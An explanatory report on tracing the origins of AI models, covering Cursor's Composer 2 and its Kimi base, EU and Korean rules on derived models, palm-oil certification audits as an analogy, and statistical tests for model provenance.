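Merging models A and B dilutes how each differs from their shared base model, but leaves the base at full strength. If the base was Qwen, the merged model still contains all of Qwen, even if an American company made A and a French company made B. The merged model's abilities aren't proportional to the mixing percentages, and it can be better or worse at a task than both A and B.

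In **distillation**, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers, or from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. No parameters have to pass from teacher to student. A developer can count the answers used, but a few thousand well-chosen ones may affect the student more than millions of routine ones. Composer 2 contains a small example. To make the model faster, Cursor added layers that predict several tokens at once, gave them fresh starting values, and trained them to reproduce the main model's predictions. These layers inherited no parameters from Kimi, though they learned to imitate a model derived from it.

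**Synthetic data** is training material written by a model, so training on another model's text is a form of distillation. The developer may get the text from a public collection that doesn't record which model wrote it. If the collection has good records, she can count the documents, and in that respect a dataset is the ingredient most like a commodity measured in tonnes. But anyone can copy the collection and train on it again, and ordinary web pages now contain so much AI-written text that the training data for most new models probably includes some of their competitors' output.

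Many products route each request to one of several models. Cursor's editor, for example, offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own, according to The Decoder. The models stay separate, so the company can log which one handled each request and could print its name beside the answer, which would be the equivalent of identity-preserved oil. Reporting only monthly totals is closer to mass balance. Those totals also depend on what is counted. An assistant could send 90 percent of its requests to a small American model that detects the user's language and leave all the difficult answers to a Chinese model.

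### How much of Composer 2 is Kimi

Most of these methods use a lot of computing power, and developers usually know roughly how much they used, so compute can serve as a common unit. Lee Robinson of Cursor said on 20 March 2026 that, for Composer 2, about a quarter "of the compute spent on the final model came from the base" and the rest from Cursor's training (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026). The Decoder reports this as a quarter of the *pretraining*, which would be a different claim, but VentureBeat also describes it as a quarter of the total compute.

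The base model accounts for a quarter of the total computing power and Cursor's own training for three quarters, so Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot had used to make Kimi K2.5.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines use the same one-third ratio as their threshold for modified models. The threshold was unchanged in the version of the Commission's *General FAQ* online in April 2026.

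One third of the original compute is one quarter of the new total, so a modifier crosses the threshold when the base's share falls below three quarters. Cursor has also reported that its own additional training accounts for 85 percent of the compute for Composer 2.5, which has the same base.

| | Base's share of total compute | Modifier's compute ÷ base's compute | Multiple of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
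| EU threshold | 75% | 0.33 | 1 |
| Composer 2 | about 25% | about 3 | about 9 |
| Composer 2.5 | about 15% | about 5.7 | about 17 |

Cursor's figures are round and unchecked by anyone outside the company, but they would have to be badly wrong for its model to fall below the criterion. In July 2025 the Commission wrote that few modifications currently met the criterion and called it "primarily forward-looking". Eight months later Cursor released a model that exceeded it about ninefold.

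So under the EU's test, Composer 2 is a new model with Cursor as its provider. It is also a derived model, because Cursor made it by training Kimi further, and Moonshot's licence covers derivative works however much computing went into them. These descriptions don't conflict, because the Commission is assigning responsibility for the model's current abilities and Moonshot is seeking credit for its work.

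The EU's answer also depends on who does the training. If Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 in the same way, the result would have counted as a later stage of the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, stresses that the threshold applies to downstream companies and never to the original provider. The same file could therefore count as a new model or an existing one, depending on who trained it. That is reasonable in a rule about responsibility but would be an odd basis for a label meant to describe the product.

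A new provider that crosses the threshold has to describe only its own modification, including the new training data. Cursor's documents would therefore cover only its three quarters of the computing. If Kimi qualifies for the open-source exemption, perhaps nobody would have to document the other quarter.

The cumulative total can matter as well. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a company that starts from someone else's weights has to include the computing behind them. The Commission gives a rule of thumb for some language models:

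operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its parameters for any one token, and if K2 used about the same number, its training took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Kimi K2.5 took at least that much, because Moonshot built it on K2. Four times this amount is 1.2 × 10²⁵, slightly over the systemic-risk threshold. The estimate is rough, because the formula is meant for models that use all their parameters at once, and the Commission accepts errors of up to 30 percent. Still, it suggests that a company could start with an open model below the threshold and train it past it.

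Cursor might reply that Composer 2 isn't a general-purpose model, because the guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks well. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg that Composer 2 "won't be able to write poems."

Computing power also measures the effort put into a modification better than it measures how much the model changed. A developer can remove many of an open model's safety refusals with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it, staying far below the threshold even though her customers would probably notice the difference. A company could also spend enormous sums on training that achieves little. The Commission calls the threshold only "indicative", and its guidelines aren't legally binding. Under the guidelines, the test is ultimately whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, which requires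 a case-by-case assessment, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog.

The Commission's accounting is particularly weak for distillation. When a company calculates its cumulative compute, it may leave out the compute that the teacher's developer used to train the teacher. It must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, so if it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts all 100. It can leave out publicly available synthetic data, which the Commission says may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. These rules are sensible for estimating the size of a training effort, but as a record of ancestry they would omit most of what the student got from its teacher.

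Cursor's next model may avoid the question because it would inherit no parameters from Kimi. The company says that it and SpaceXAI are training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* on 30 November that Cursor itself had become Grok Build. The new model could still learn from Kimi indirectly if the companies included Composer's output in the training data.

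### What makes a model Chinese

A study of South Korean developers shows how much the choice of test matters. Rockbridge Network Korea identified the base of each of the 1,845 models that Korean developers published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. It found that 49.3 percent had a Chinese base, 35.9 percent an American one and 14.9 percent a Korean one, according to Lee (2026), in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*. Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for 46.8 percent.

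If Rockbridge had sorted the same models by the developer's nationality, they would all have been Korean. Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models*, describes the Chinese-based ones as "built on Chinese technology", which is fair as long as readers don't think Chinese companies run them. The word "services" in Lee's headline is more misleading, because a published model may be an experiment that never goes into a product.

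An official writing a definition for the proposed US website notice could choose among several tests. Composer 2 would be American if judged by who released it or who did most of its training, but Chinese if judged by where its first weights came from. If the test is who runs the servers, Moonshot's nationality is irrelevant, because Moonshot didn't run them.

Bessent has threatened sanctions over the possibility that Chinese developers distilled American models. If they did, a test of origin that counted distillation would classify their models as partly American. A Korean model built on one of them would also descend from an American model.

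The right test of origin depends on the purpose of the notice. Who operates the servers matters most for customer data, but the source of the inherited weights is a better guide to hidden flaws or political bias, because further training may not remove such behaviour. A government worried about dependence needs to know whether a foreign company could cut off the supply. The company can't cut off access to a copy already on someone else's machine, but it can withhold the next version. "Chinese model" covers all of these cases, so readers of a notice with only those words would have to guess which worry applied.

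Officials could avoid some of this by making companies state a few facts separately, such as who developed the base model, who trained it further and who runs the servers. Officials then wouldn't have to decide what percentage of a model is Chinese, a question with no good answer.

### Naver's borrowed encoder

The South Korean government had to decide this while running a contest to develop a national foundation model and reduce the country's dependence on foreign technology. Five teams had entered. In early January 2026, developers found that part of the model from Naver Cloud, which belongs to a large Korean internet company, closely resembled part of Alibaba's Qwen.

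The part was the vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers the language model can use. According to *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026), the two encoders' weights had a cosine similarity of 99.51 percent. This measure treats each list of weights as a direction and compares the two. Identical directions score 100 percent, while encoders trained separately by two teams would normally score close to zero.

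Naver admitted using the encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*, Naver said it had wanted to optimize the whole system efficiently and that people should distinguish the encoder from the parts it had developed independently. It also told the government that it had its own encoder and had made only minimal use of Qwen's. The government didn't consider that explanation because it came after the evaluation had begun.

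On 15 January the Ministry of Science and ICT eliminated Naver Cloud, which had used the weights of Qwen's encoder unchanged. The Asia Business Daily reports that the ministry let teams use open-source components but required them to show that they had reinitialized the weights (replaced the trained numbers with fresh starting values) and retrained them on their own data. A team could therefore copy the encoder's design but not the weights Alibaba had trained.

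According to VentureSquare, Naver was among the four teams that passed on performance, and the government had planned to drop only one team. It dropped two instead, NC AI for its scores and Naver for failing on originality. The ministry didn't publish the detailed scores, so outsiders can't check how it weighed independence against quality.

The Korean rule is much stricter than the EU's threshold. Composer 2 would fail it regardless of how much further training Cursor did, because Cursor started from Kimi's trained weights and kept them. Encoders are usually a small part of models like Naver's, so its model was probably overwhelmingly Korean by share of computing. But a team that reinitialized all the weights and trained on answers from Qwen might pass, depending on whether the ministry counted those answers as the team's own data.

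Bizhankook describes the independence criterion as freedom from external control or interference. The ban on inherited weights seems stricter than that aim requires. The Asia Business Daily suggested that Alibaba might revoke its licence, which would be a problem for a national model, but Naver said it had a replacement ready. If so, Alibaba would have had little power over the project. But a ban on inherited weights is easier to enforce, because an evaluator can compare two files more easily than judge how hard it would be to replace one.

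Even this rule left room for argument. Evaluators also raised issues about another team, Upstage, as part of the same "from scratch" controversy, but Upstage advanced. It was still in the contest in August with LG AI Research and SK Telecom, after the ministry had cut a later entrant, Motif Technologies, despite its strong results on international tests (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027.

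In September, after Naver Cloud's failure, the same ministry still picked a consortium led by the company to develop a different sovereign AI model, for cybersecurity. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the consortium beat a group led by SK Telecom on the breadth of its partnerships, its technology and its strategy.

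## Who audits certified producers, and what audits miss

Evaluators could check Naver's claim by comparing two files of numbers, but no test of palm oil can show how a grower treated workers or a forest. RSPO's label therefore depends on auditors whom the grower chooses and pays. They visit the plantations, read the records and ask questions.

### From the contract to the certificate

To be certified, a grower has to join RSPO and then hire a certification body. RSPO (2020) set out the steps in audit rules that applied until May 2026, and the rules that replaced them keep much of the sequence. Before signing a contract, the certification body confirms that the grower has told RSPO about any land it cleared without the required conservation checks.

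Control Union's *RSPO P&C Certification Rules* (2026) describe how one certifier then sets its price by reviewing the application, rating the risks and working out how many days the audit will take. The guideline for a mill with one estate is nine person-days, or three days for a team of three. The certifier announces the audit on RSPO's website at least a month ahead so that villagers, unions and campaigners can send comments, which also gives the mill's managers that month to prepare.

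On site, the auditors read documents, check fields and interview workers and neighbours. If more than four estates supply the mill, they may visit a sample. Under the 2020 rules the smallest permitted number of estates was

x = z√y,

where y is the number of estates and z is 0.8 for low risk, 1.2 for medium risk and 2 for high risk. For a mill with 16 estates, the auditors had to visit at least four at low risk (0.8 × 4 = 3.2, rounded up) and eight at high risk. They also had to reach every estate at some point in the certificate's five-year life.

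The auditors grade a failure as major if RSPO has marked the requirement as critical, and as minor otherwise. Before leaving, they go through the list of failures with the managers. A new applicant has up to twelve months to fix its major failures and gets no certificate until it does. An outside reviewer comments on the draft report. The certifier, not RSPO, then decides whether to certify, but the mill also needs a yearly licence from RSPO to trade its oil as certified.

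Auditors return every year. If they find a major failure, the grower has 90 days to fix it before the certifier suspends the certificate. A minor failure not fixed by the next audit becomes a major one. If auditors find the same major failure in two consecutive audits, the certifier suspends the certificate immediately.

RSPO's members have argued over how many major failures should bring immediate suspension. The 2020 rules set the limit at five under any one of the standard's seven principles, so a plantation could have four under each, 28 in all, and stay certified while it fixed them. According to RSPO's *Assurance Standing Committee 23rd Meeting (virtual) Minutes of Meeting* (2025), staff proposed adding an overall limit of 15, based on an average of 13 per assessment in audit data plus some margin. One member replied that the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which runs a similar scheme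 for timber, treats five as a sign of systemic trouble. Another, who had worked in auditing, thought even 13 was too many.

Staff also told the committee that the new limit would affect only 1 percent of certified units. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 13, because nearly all plantations would then have to be just below the limit of 15. Perhaps the 13 includes minor failures. The committee didn't agree on a number that day, but BSI's *RSPO Information and Certification Requirements* (2026), a certifier's guide for its clients, gives 15 as the limit. The new audit rules took effect on 14 May 2026, according to RSPO (2026).

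### The grower pays

Certifiers depend on fees from the growers they audit. A certifier whose auditors report every failure may lose clients to a competitor known for leniency. This pressure can weaken audits even without bribery, if auditors give clients the benefit of the doubt a little too often.

RSPO has several rules against this. A certifier may not have advised the grower on related matters in the previous three years, and no one may lead more than two audits of the same plantation in a row. A committee of at least three outsiders must review the certifier's impartiality each year. Under the 2020 rules, a grower could change certifiers only once in five years without RSPO's permission, and normally not while it had major failures outstanding, which made it harder to shop around for a more lenient auditor.

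Other safeguards are weaker than they sound. An "unannounced" audit after a complaint could come with three working days' notice if there were legal or practical obstacles to a surprise visit. Control Union bills the grower separately for this audit. The certifier hires the outside reviewer. Since May 2026, certifiers haven't had to send the reviewers' reports to RSPO, because RSPO is still building parts of its software for handling audits.

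One argument for letting growers pay their certifiers is that growers benefit commercially from the label. Another is that a certifier that sells worthless certificates may lose its accreditation. Assurance Services International (ASI), which accredits RSPO's certifiers, monitors their work and can suspend or withdraw their accreditation. Campaigners investigated plantations to find out whether that threat outweighs a certifier's wish to keep a client.

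### The Watchmen investigations

In November 2015 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group based in London and Washington, and the Malaysian organization Grassroots published *Who Watches the Watchmen?* According to Lang's *Sustainable palm oil?*, the 2015 report alleged that fraud was common, that some auditors had conflicts of interest or colluded with the growers they inspected, and that the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) handled complaints badly. EIA also said that auditors had overlooked Indigenous land claims and the risk that plantations were using trafficked workers.

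The Forest Peoples Programme, a human rights group, and its partners alleged that the certifier Mutuagung Lestari approved Golden Agri-Resources, a large palm oil company, in 2014 despite violations that were already publicly documented. They concluded that the assessors seemed to have colluded with the company. That is an inference, since an auditor who never looked for violations could have produced the same report. The report would be of little use to a buyer in either case.

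In another case, the Malaysian grower IOI faced a complaint about a land conflict with a community in Sarawak. To examine the complaint, IOI hired assessors from the firm that had certified it, which is now part of Intertek. RSPO posted their assessment on its page about the case. Under RSPO's 2020 rules, certifiers may not take such contracts from their clients.

RSPO accepted much of the criticism. It promised to assess all auditors thoroughly by the end of 2016, according to Eco-Business' *RSPO label under fresh scrutiny*. Its members voted for reform at their annual meeting that week. An RSPO official told Mongabay's *RSPO pledges reform after NGO exposes shoddy palm oil audits* (2015) that one certifier in the report, TÜV NORD, had lost its place in the scheme the year before. RSPO then set up an Assurance Task Force to carry out the reforms.

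The task force first met in November 2016, the month its recommendations were due. Four years after the original investigation, EIA and Grassroots' *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2019) counted 43 percent of the task force's activities as complete in the latest official update. RSPO had asked a consultant for ways to separate certifiers financially from the companies they audit, but she recommended against separation and didn't set out the options. RSPO's *ATF Review Report* describes another difficulty: the terms of reference added a good deal of work to what members had voted for.

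RSPO objected to "glaring inaccuracies" in the second investigation. EIA denied there were any in its *Open letter to the RSPO following criticisms of ‘Who Watches the Watchmen?’* and pointed out that it had given credit for training, monitoring and a better standard. Adam Harrison, a former RSPO board member, later reviewed the reforms and agreed with some of EIA's criticism, according to EIA's *Sustainable palm oil watchdog’s credibility questioned by independent review*. EIA and Grassroots were parties to several of the disputes they described, so confirmation from people with no stake in them is stronger evidence than another campaign report.

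The best evidence in the 2019 investigation came from ASI, whose assessors accompany some audits to watch the auditors work. Certifiers recorded 50 percent more failures overall, and 90 percent more major ones, in those audits than in audits ASI did not observe. Some of that gap may exist because ASI chose to watch riskier plantations, but results from one mill in Indonesian Borneo, owned by REA Kaltim, suggest that the observer makes a difference. The mill's audit found 17 major failures in 2018, when ASI was present, and three a year later.

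REA Kaltim cleared land on one estate between 2005 and 2008 without the required conservation assessment. It could have fixed problems such as poor housing or missing protective equipment in a year, but it couldn't undo the clearing. Auditors had certified the estate since 2012, and their reports mentioned the clearing from 2016, but nobody recorded it as a failure until the audit that ASI watched. In 2019 the mill's certificate no longer covered the estate.

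Profundo, a research company, visited four certified plantations in Indonesia in late 2017 and found low or very low compliance on labour issues at all of them. The sample is small, but RSPO commissioned the research, so it can't easily dismiss the result as campaigning.

Timber certification had similar trouble. In March 2023 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its media partners published *Deforestation Inc.*, a series mainly about forest products. ICIJ identified 48 auditing firms that had certified companies accused of offences such as illegal logging. It counted more than 340 certified companies that communities, campaigners or governments had accused of environmental crimes or other wrongdoing since 1998. About 50 of them held a certificate when a government agency fined or convicted them. These fines and convictions are better evidence than the accusations,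 which anyone can make. Neither number shows how often certification fails, since tens of thousands of companies hold timber certificates.

In May 2025, ASI told RSPO's committee that the average number of failures in its assessments matched that in other schemes, and that the failures were less systematic than in 2015. It planned 93 assessments that year, a fifth more than in 2024. It was also shifting from accompanying auditors to examining certified companies more independently, which should help because auditors behave differently when an inspector is with them. RSPO's new rules add a pre-audit stage, mandatory since September 2026, partly to identify vulnerable workers and affected communities before the main visit, but the grower still chooses and pays the certifier.

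### Muara Tae and the complaints procedure

Someone who thinks a certified plantation is breaking the rules complains first to the certifier, which has 60 days to resolve the matter. If that fails, the complaint goes to ASI. Broader complaints about a member company's conduct go to RSPO, whose Complaints Panel can order investigations, stop a company from clearing land or suspend its certificates. The two sides can also try mediation through a separate Dispute Settlement Facility, and since 2017 they have been able to appeal.

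The dispute over Muara Tae, an Indigenous community in East Kalimantan, involved most of the certification system. In 2012 a subsidiary of the palm oil company First Resources submitted the assessments that RSPO requires before new planting. The assessors had done the work after the company started clearing land, and they left out the community, which hadn't consented to the plantation. They later blamed the omission on their sampling. TÜV NORD's Indonesian branch approved the documents without visiting the site.

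EIA complained to RSPO, which eventually confirmed the allegations. The auditor, TÜV NORD, rejected them and opened its own investigation, in which it consulted the company and the assessors but not the villagers. The complaint then led ASI to end TÜV NORD's accreditation.

The villagers got much less. They and the company couldn't agree on a mediator, so nobody mapped the disputed land with both sides present. First Resources agreed not to develop 892 hectares, about a fifth of the 4,304 hectares that EIA had said might belong to the community. In December 2015 RSPO closed the complaint as "unresolved".

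First Resources later had two mills certified, although RSPO requires a company to be settling land conflicts on its uncertified plantations too. The auditors, from BSI and Mutuagung Lestari, wrote that they had found no information about any such conflict in public sources or on RSPO's website. By then, one such conflict was among the best-known land conflicts in Indonesia, and it was still going on in November 2019.

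RSPO was often slow to resolve complaints. In October 2019 it had 38 open complaints, about a third of them more than three years old, and the average complaint took 700 days to close. That September, RSPO's staff admitted they lacked precise knowledge of the Golden Agri-Resources case, open since October 2014, and asked the complainants to send their documents again. ASI receives few complaints about RSPO's certifiers. It received only two in 2024, including one about ASI itself. Auditors may have improved, or villagers may not know where to complain.

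Suspension can hurt a large exporter. RSPO suspended IOI in April 2016, after a separate complaint about clearing in Indonesian Borneo, and Unilever, Mars and Kellogg stopped buying from it. IOI sued RSPO, dropped the case within weeks and got its certificates back in August after promising changes. But the older Sarawak dispute, over which RSPO had sanctioned IOI in 2012, remained open. In 2018 the Complaints Panel provisionally accepted a plan to resolve it, which IOI had prepared with help from Grassroots, one of the complainants. Suspension does less harm to a company whose customers mostly care less about certification, and such a company can leave RSPO. EIA and Grassroots suspected that RSPO was lenient with members because they might leave.

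### The Gujarat trial

None of these cases can show what would happen if growers stopped choosing their auditors, but economists have tested that change with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. Private auditors measured what came out of the chimneys and drains and reported to the state's pollution regulator, which could order a factory to close. As with palm oil, the factory chose the auditor and negotiated the fee. The fee was often too low to cover a proper set of measurements.

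The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system, which ran for two years. The rest carried on as before.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory hired one | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a fixed fee that covered the cost of proper measurement |
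| Re-checks | Auditors expected none | Engineers repeated measurements at a random sample of factories |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks |

To test the existing system's honesty, the researchers also had engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, which honest error wouldn't produce. Many auditors were probably inventing numbers without measuring anything.

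Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The factories then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between factories) on a combined measure of air and water pollution. The average improvement was modest, but it came mostly from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear once the regulator could see their real readings.

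The trial doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the factories in the new system got all of them together. No group had randomly assigned auditors who were still paid by the factory, or re-checks without central payment. The higher fee may also have mattered, because it has to cover the cost of taking measurements. The reward for accuracy began only in the second year, but comparing the two years can't isolate its effect, because auditors were also gaining experience with the new system.

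The new system is unlikely to have worked merely by bringing in better or more honest auditors, because some firms worked under both systems in the same period and reported more honestly when a factory wasn't their client. More training, the main thing that RSPO's task force managed to deliver, wouldn't have fixed Gujarat's problem, because the auditors there already knew how to take a reading.

In a related trial in Gujarat, the same economists roughly doubled the number of government inspections at some factories. Inspectors caught more violations, but average pollution hardly changed, so more visits alone don't necessarily achieve much. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

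RSPO would have a harder time copying the design. A second engineer can check a dust reading within weeks, but two honest auditors can disagree about whether a village consented to a plantation ten years ago. Assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from, and in May 2025 only ten accredited certifiers could audit plantations, with only two active in Latin America. RSPO members can also escape its oversight by giving up their membership, whereas the factories couldn't escape their regulator. But RSPO could still collect the fees itself and repeat a random sample of audits soon afterwards, using a different team and without warning the certifier. Such repeat audits would test the certifier's work better than sending an observer on the original visit.

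### Certificates for AI

An AI bill of materials currently gets less scrutiny than a palm oil producer gets in a bad audit. Norwick Software, the fictional maker of the hotel assistant ReplyDesk, could sign one that omitted the product's Chinese base model, and no auditor would visit to check. Some certificates for AI companies do involve real auditors, but they certify things other than the bill of materials.

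The best known is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and records a company uses to run part of its work. To meet the standard, a company has to assess the risks and effects of its AI, assign responsibility for them, set rules for suppliers and data, and keep checking that these measures work. The International Organization for Standardization, which wrote the standard with a sister body, doesn't certify anyone. Like palm growers, companies hire a certification body, which an accreditation body may oversee. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had a certificate from the American auditing firm Schellman.

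Accredited certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the same general standard for bodies that certify management systems that RSPO requires its certifiers to follow. They also make yearly visits, as RSPO's certifiers do, but the certificate usually lasts three years instead of five. Since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set extra requirements for those who audit AI management systems, including their competence. These standards do not change who pays for the audits. No public study comparable to the Gujarat trial has measured how often audits of AI management systems miss something.

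Even a perfect audit under ISO/IEC 42001 wouldn't answer the hotel's question, because the certificate covers how a company manages its AI, not a particular model. An auditor who looked at how Norwick chooses its suppliers and whether it records where its data came from might well come across Osprey-32B, the Chinese base model. But Norwick could carefully follow an excellent procedure for choosing base models and still not tell its customers which one it chose. The certificate would be accurate, but a hotel manager would be mistaken to take it as assurance about ReplyDesk's origin.

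The Fairly Trained mark is closer to a provenance label. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had resigned from the AI company Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, launched the non-profit behind it in January 2024. To earn its Licensed Model certification, a developer must train only on works that it owns or has licensed, that carry a suitable open licence, or that are in the public domain. The developer must also keep records of what it used and have a process for checking the rights. The first nine certified companies mostly made music, and KL3M, a language model for legal work, was certified in March 2024.

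Fairly Trained both writes its standard and decides who meets it, two jobs that RSPO keeps separate. It bases each decision on a written submission from the developer, which pays a fee. If a developer left a scraped collection of songs out of its submission, the omission could be hard to catch, although a former employee or a rights holder might expose it. The mark concerns permission to use the training data. It doesn't certify that a model is safe or identify the model inside another company's product.

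An auditor of embedded models would have some advantages over one on a plantation. She could ask Norwick for its training records and the file it started from, then compare that file's hash with the one Osprey Lab published. A second auditor could repeat the comparison a month later and get the same answer, which isn't possible with a chimney reading or an interview. For the rented model, both could ask for the supplier's invoices. Random re-checks, the part of the Gujarat design that RSPO would find hardest to copy, would be fairly cheap here.

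The auditor would still need to know that the file Norwick showed her was the one used to answer hotel guests. She would have to inspect the servers, or test the live product, on a day that Norwick hadn't chosen. A month's public notice gives villagers time to prepare for an RSPO audit, but it would give a software company more than enough time to switch models and switch back afterwards. DoorDash told the House committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately.

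## Testing which model a product runs

A developer identified Kimi inside Composer 2 by a name in Cursor's network traffic, which Cursor could have changed. A model's weights and the way it answers are harder to change, so an auditor who doubts Norwick's records can test those instead. If Norwick gives her the weights of Norwick-Chat 2, she can compare them with those of Osprey-32B, the Chinese model it was supposedly made from. If she has only the chat window on a hotel's website, she has to compare the two models' answers.

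### Comparing weights

Korean developers used a simple weight comparison to find that Naver's vision encoder was 99.51 percent similar to Alibaba's. A lot of further training can make the similarity much lower, and an auditor then needs to know how similar two unrelated models would be. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) presents a way to calculate this.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units, and the order in which they are stored doesn't affect the model's answers. Training starts from random numbers, so two teams that train separately end up with their units in unrelated orders. A developer who trains an existing model further normally leaves the units where they were. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. For unrelated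 models, every pairing is equally likely, so researchers can calculate exactly how often a given match would occur by chance.

The team tried this on 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs and marked none of the others as related. They also trained two models on the same data with different random starts, and the test correctly found no relation, so shared training data doesn't cause a false match. A second version works on models of different designs and can find single layers that came from another model, but it doesn't give exact probabilities.

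"Related" here includes two models that developers made separately from the same base, so a positive result doesn't show which model came first. A model distilled from another counts as unrelated, because it inherited no weights. The heaviest retraining that the researchers mention is Llemma's, which added 37.5 percent to the number of tokens used to train Llama 2. Cursor says it used about three times Kimi's original computing power on Composer 2, far outside that range, so the test might not work as well on that model.

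### Comparing answers

Most customers never get the weights of the model inside a product, so they need a test that uses only its outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes such a test for whether a suspect model was derived from a particular base model. The tester gives unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", to both models and to several unrelated models, called controls, and records the next token each model produces. The tester concludes that the suspect was derived from the base only if it agrees with the base significantly more often than with any of the controls.

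The researchers tested this on two collections of models from Hugging Face. One had 100 models derived from ten popular base models, and the other had 383 known derivations among smaller models.

| | Prompts | Share of derived models found | Share of positive verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular base models | 500 | 81% | 100% |
| Smaller, more varied models | 500 | 56% | 95% |
| Both collections | 3,000 | 80–90% | 90–95% |

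With more prompts, the test found more derived models but also falsely flagged more models, because it picked up weak similarities, some of them unrelated to descent. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, test whether a suspect model is related to a base model by using 40 multiple-choice questions that the base model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model doesn't, much as a teacher spots copying by looking for shared mistakes. They tested 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of unrelated pairs, their test found 87.8 percent of the related ones, while the older test of Nikolić and colleagues found 19.4 percent. Much of that gap came from the prompts' format, because the older test does worse when the base model gets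 plain text and the suspect gets chat messages. With plain text for both, the strongest older method found 81.6 percent and the new one 89.8 percent.

An inspector looking for missing warning labels has to test many compliant products, so even a 1 percent false-alarm rate can be too high. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 products contain an undeclared model. An inspector using the multiple-choice test would find about 18 of them and wrongly accuse about 10 other companies, so more than a third of the accused companies would be innocent. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the score as the only basis for enforcement.

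### A test on 500 prompts

Suppose the auditor gives 500 prompts to ReplyDesk, Osprey-32B and a set of controls. ReplyDesk's answers agree with Osprey's on 310 prompts (62 percent) and with the closest control's on 250 (50 percent).

In a simple binomial model, each prompt is like the toss of a coin, and an unrelated model agrees with ReplyDesk half the time. The standard error, which measures how far the agreement rate typically strays by chance, is

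√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.0224.

Osprey's lead over the control is therefore

(0.62 − 0.50) / 0.0224 ≈ 5.4 standard errors.

Chance would produce a lead this large less than once in ten million tests.

That overstates the precision a little, because the control's 50 percent is also an estimate. If the two rates came from separate samples of 500 prompts, the lead would be about 3.8 standard errors. But both models answered the same prompts, so the auditor should count the prompts on which only one of them agreed with ReplyDesk. Depending on that count, the lead is between 2.9 and 7.7 standard errors. Chance in the choice of prompts would rarely produce even the lowest figure.

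The most important alternative to descent as an explanation is shared training data. Nikolić and colleagues list pairs of base models that agree unusually often. Two versions of Pythia, a family of research models, agreed on 62 percent of prompts, as often as ReplyDesk and Osprey. Their developers had trained them separately on nearly the same text. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, also found that separately trained models with similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant. With 5,000 prompts and the same percentages, Osprey's lead would be 17 standard errors, but shared data would explain it just as well.

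The result also depends on **the choice of controls**. Adding an unrelated model that agreed with ReplyDesk on 60 percent of prompts would cut Osprey's lead to 0.9 standard errors. Someone who wanted to accuse Norwick could deliberately leave out the most similar models. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls with their more varied collection, fewer than 10 percent of the positive verdicts were right. An auditor should therefore choose controls with similar abilities and training, and publish the list before she starts. If she tries many possible base models and reports only the best match, she has to allow for that too.

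A control that is an unrecognized relative causes the opposite error, because its frequent agreement hides real descent. The researchers' list of base models includes both Qwen1.5-0.5B and Sailor-0.5B, which its developers made by training Qwen1.5 further. The two models agree on 61 percent of prompts.

The test also does not show **which model descends from the other**. ReplyDesk and Osprey could agree just as often if Osprey Lab had started from Norwick's model, or if both companies had started from a third. Release dates can often rule out the first possibility, but the auditor would have to test other base models to examine the second. Norwick could also have trained its model on Osprey's answers without using Osprey's weights.

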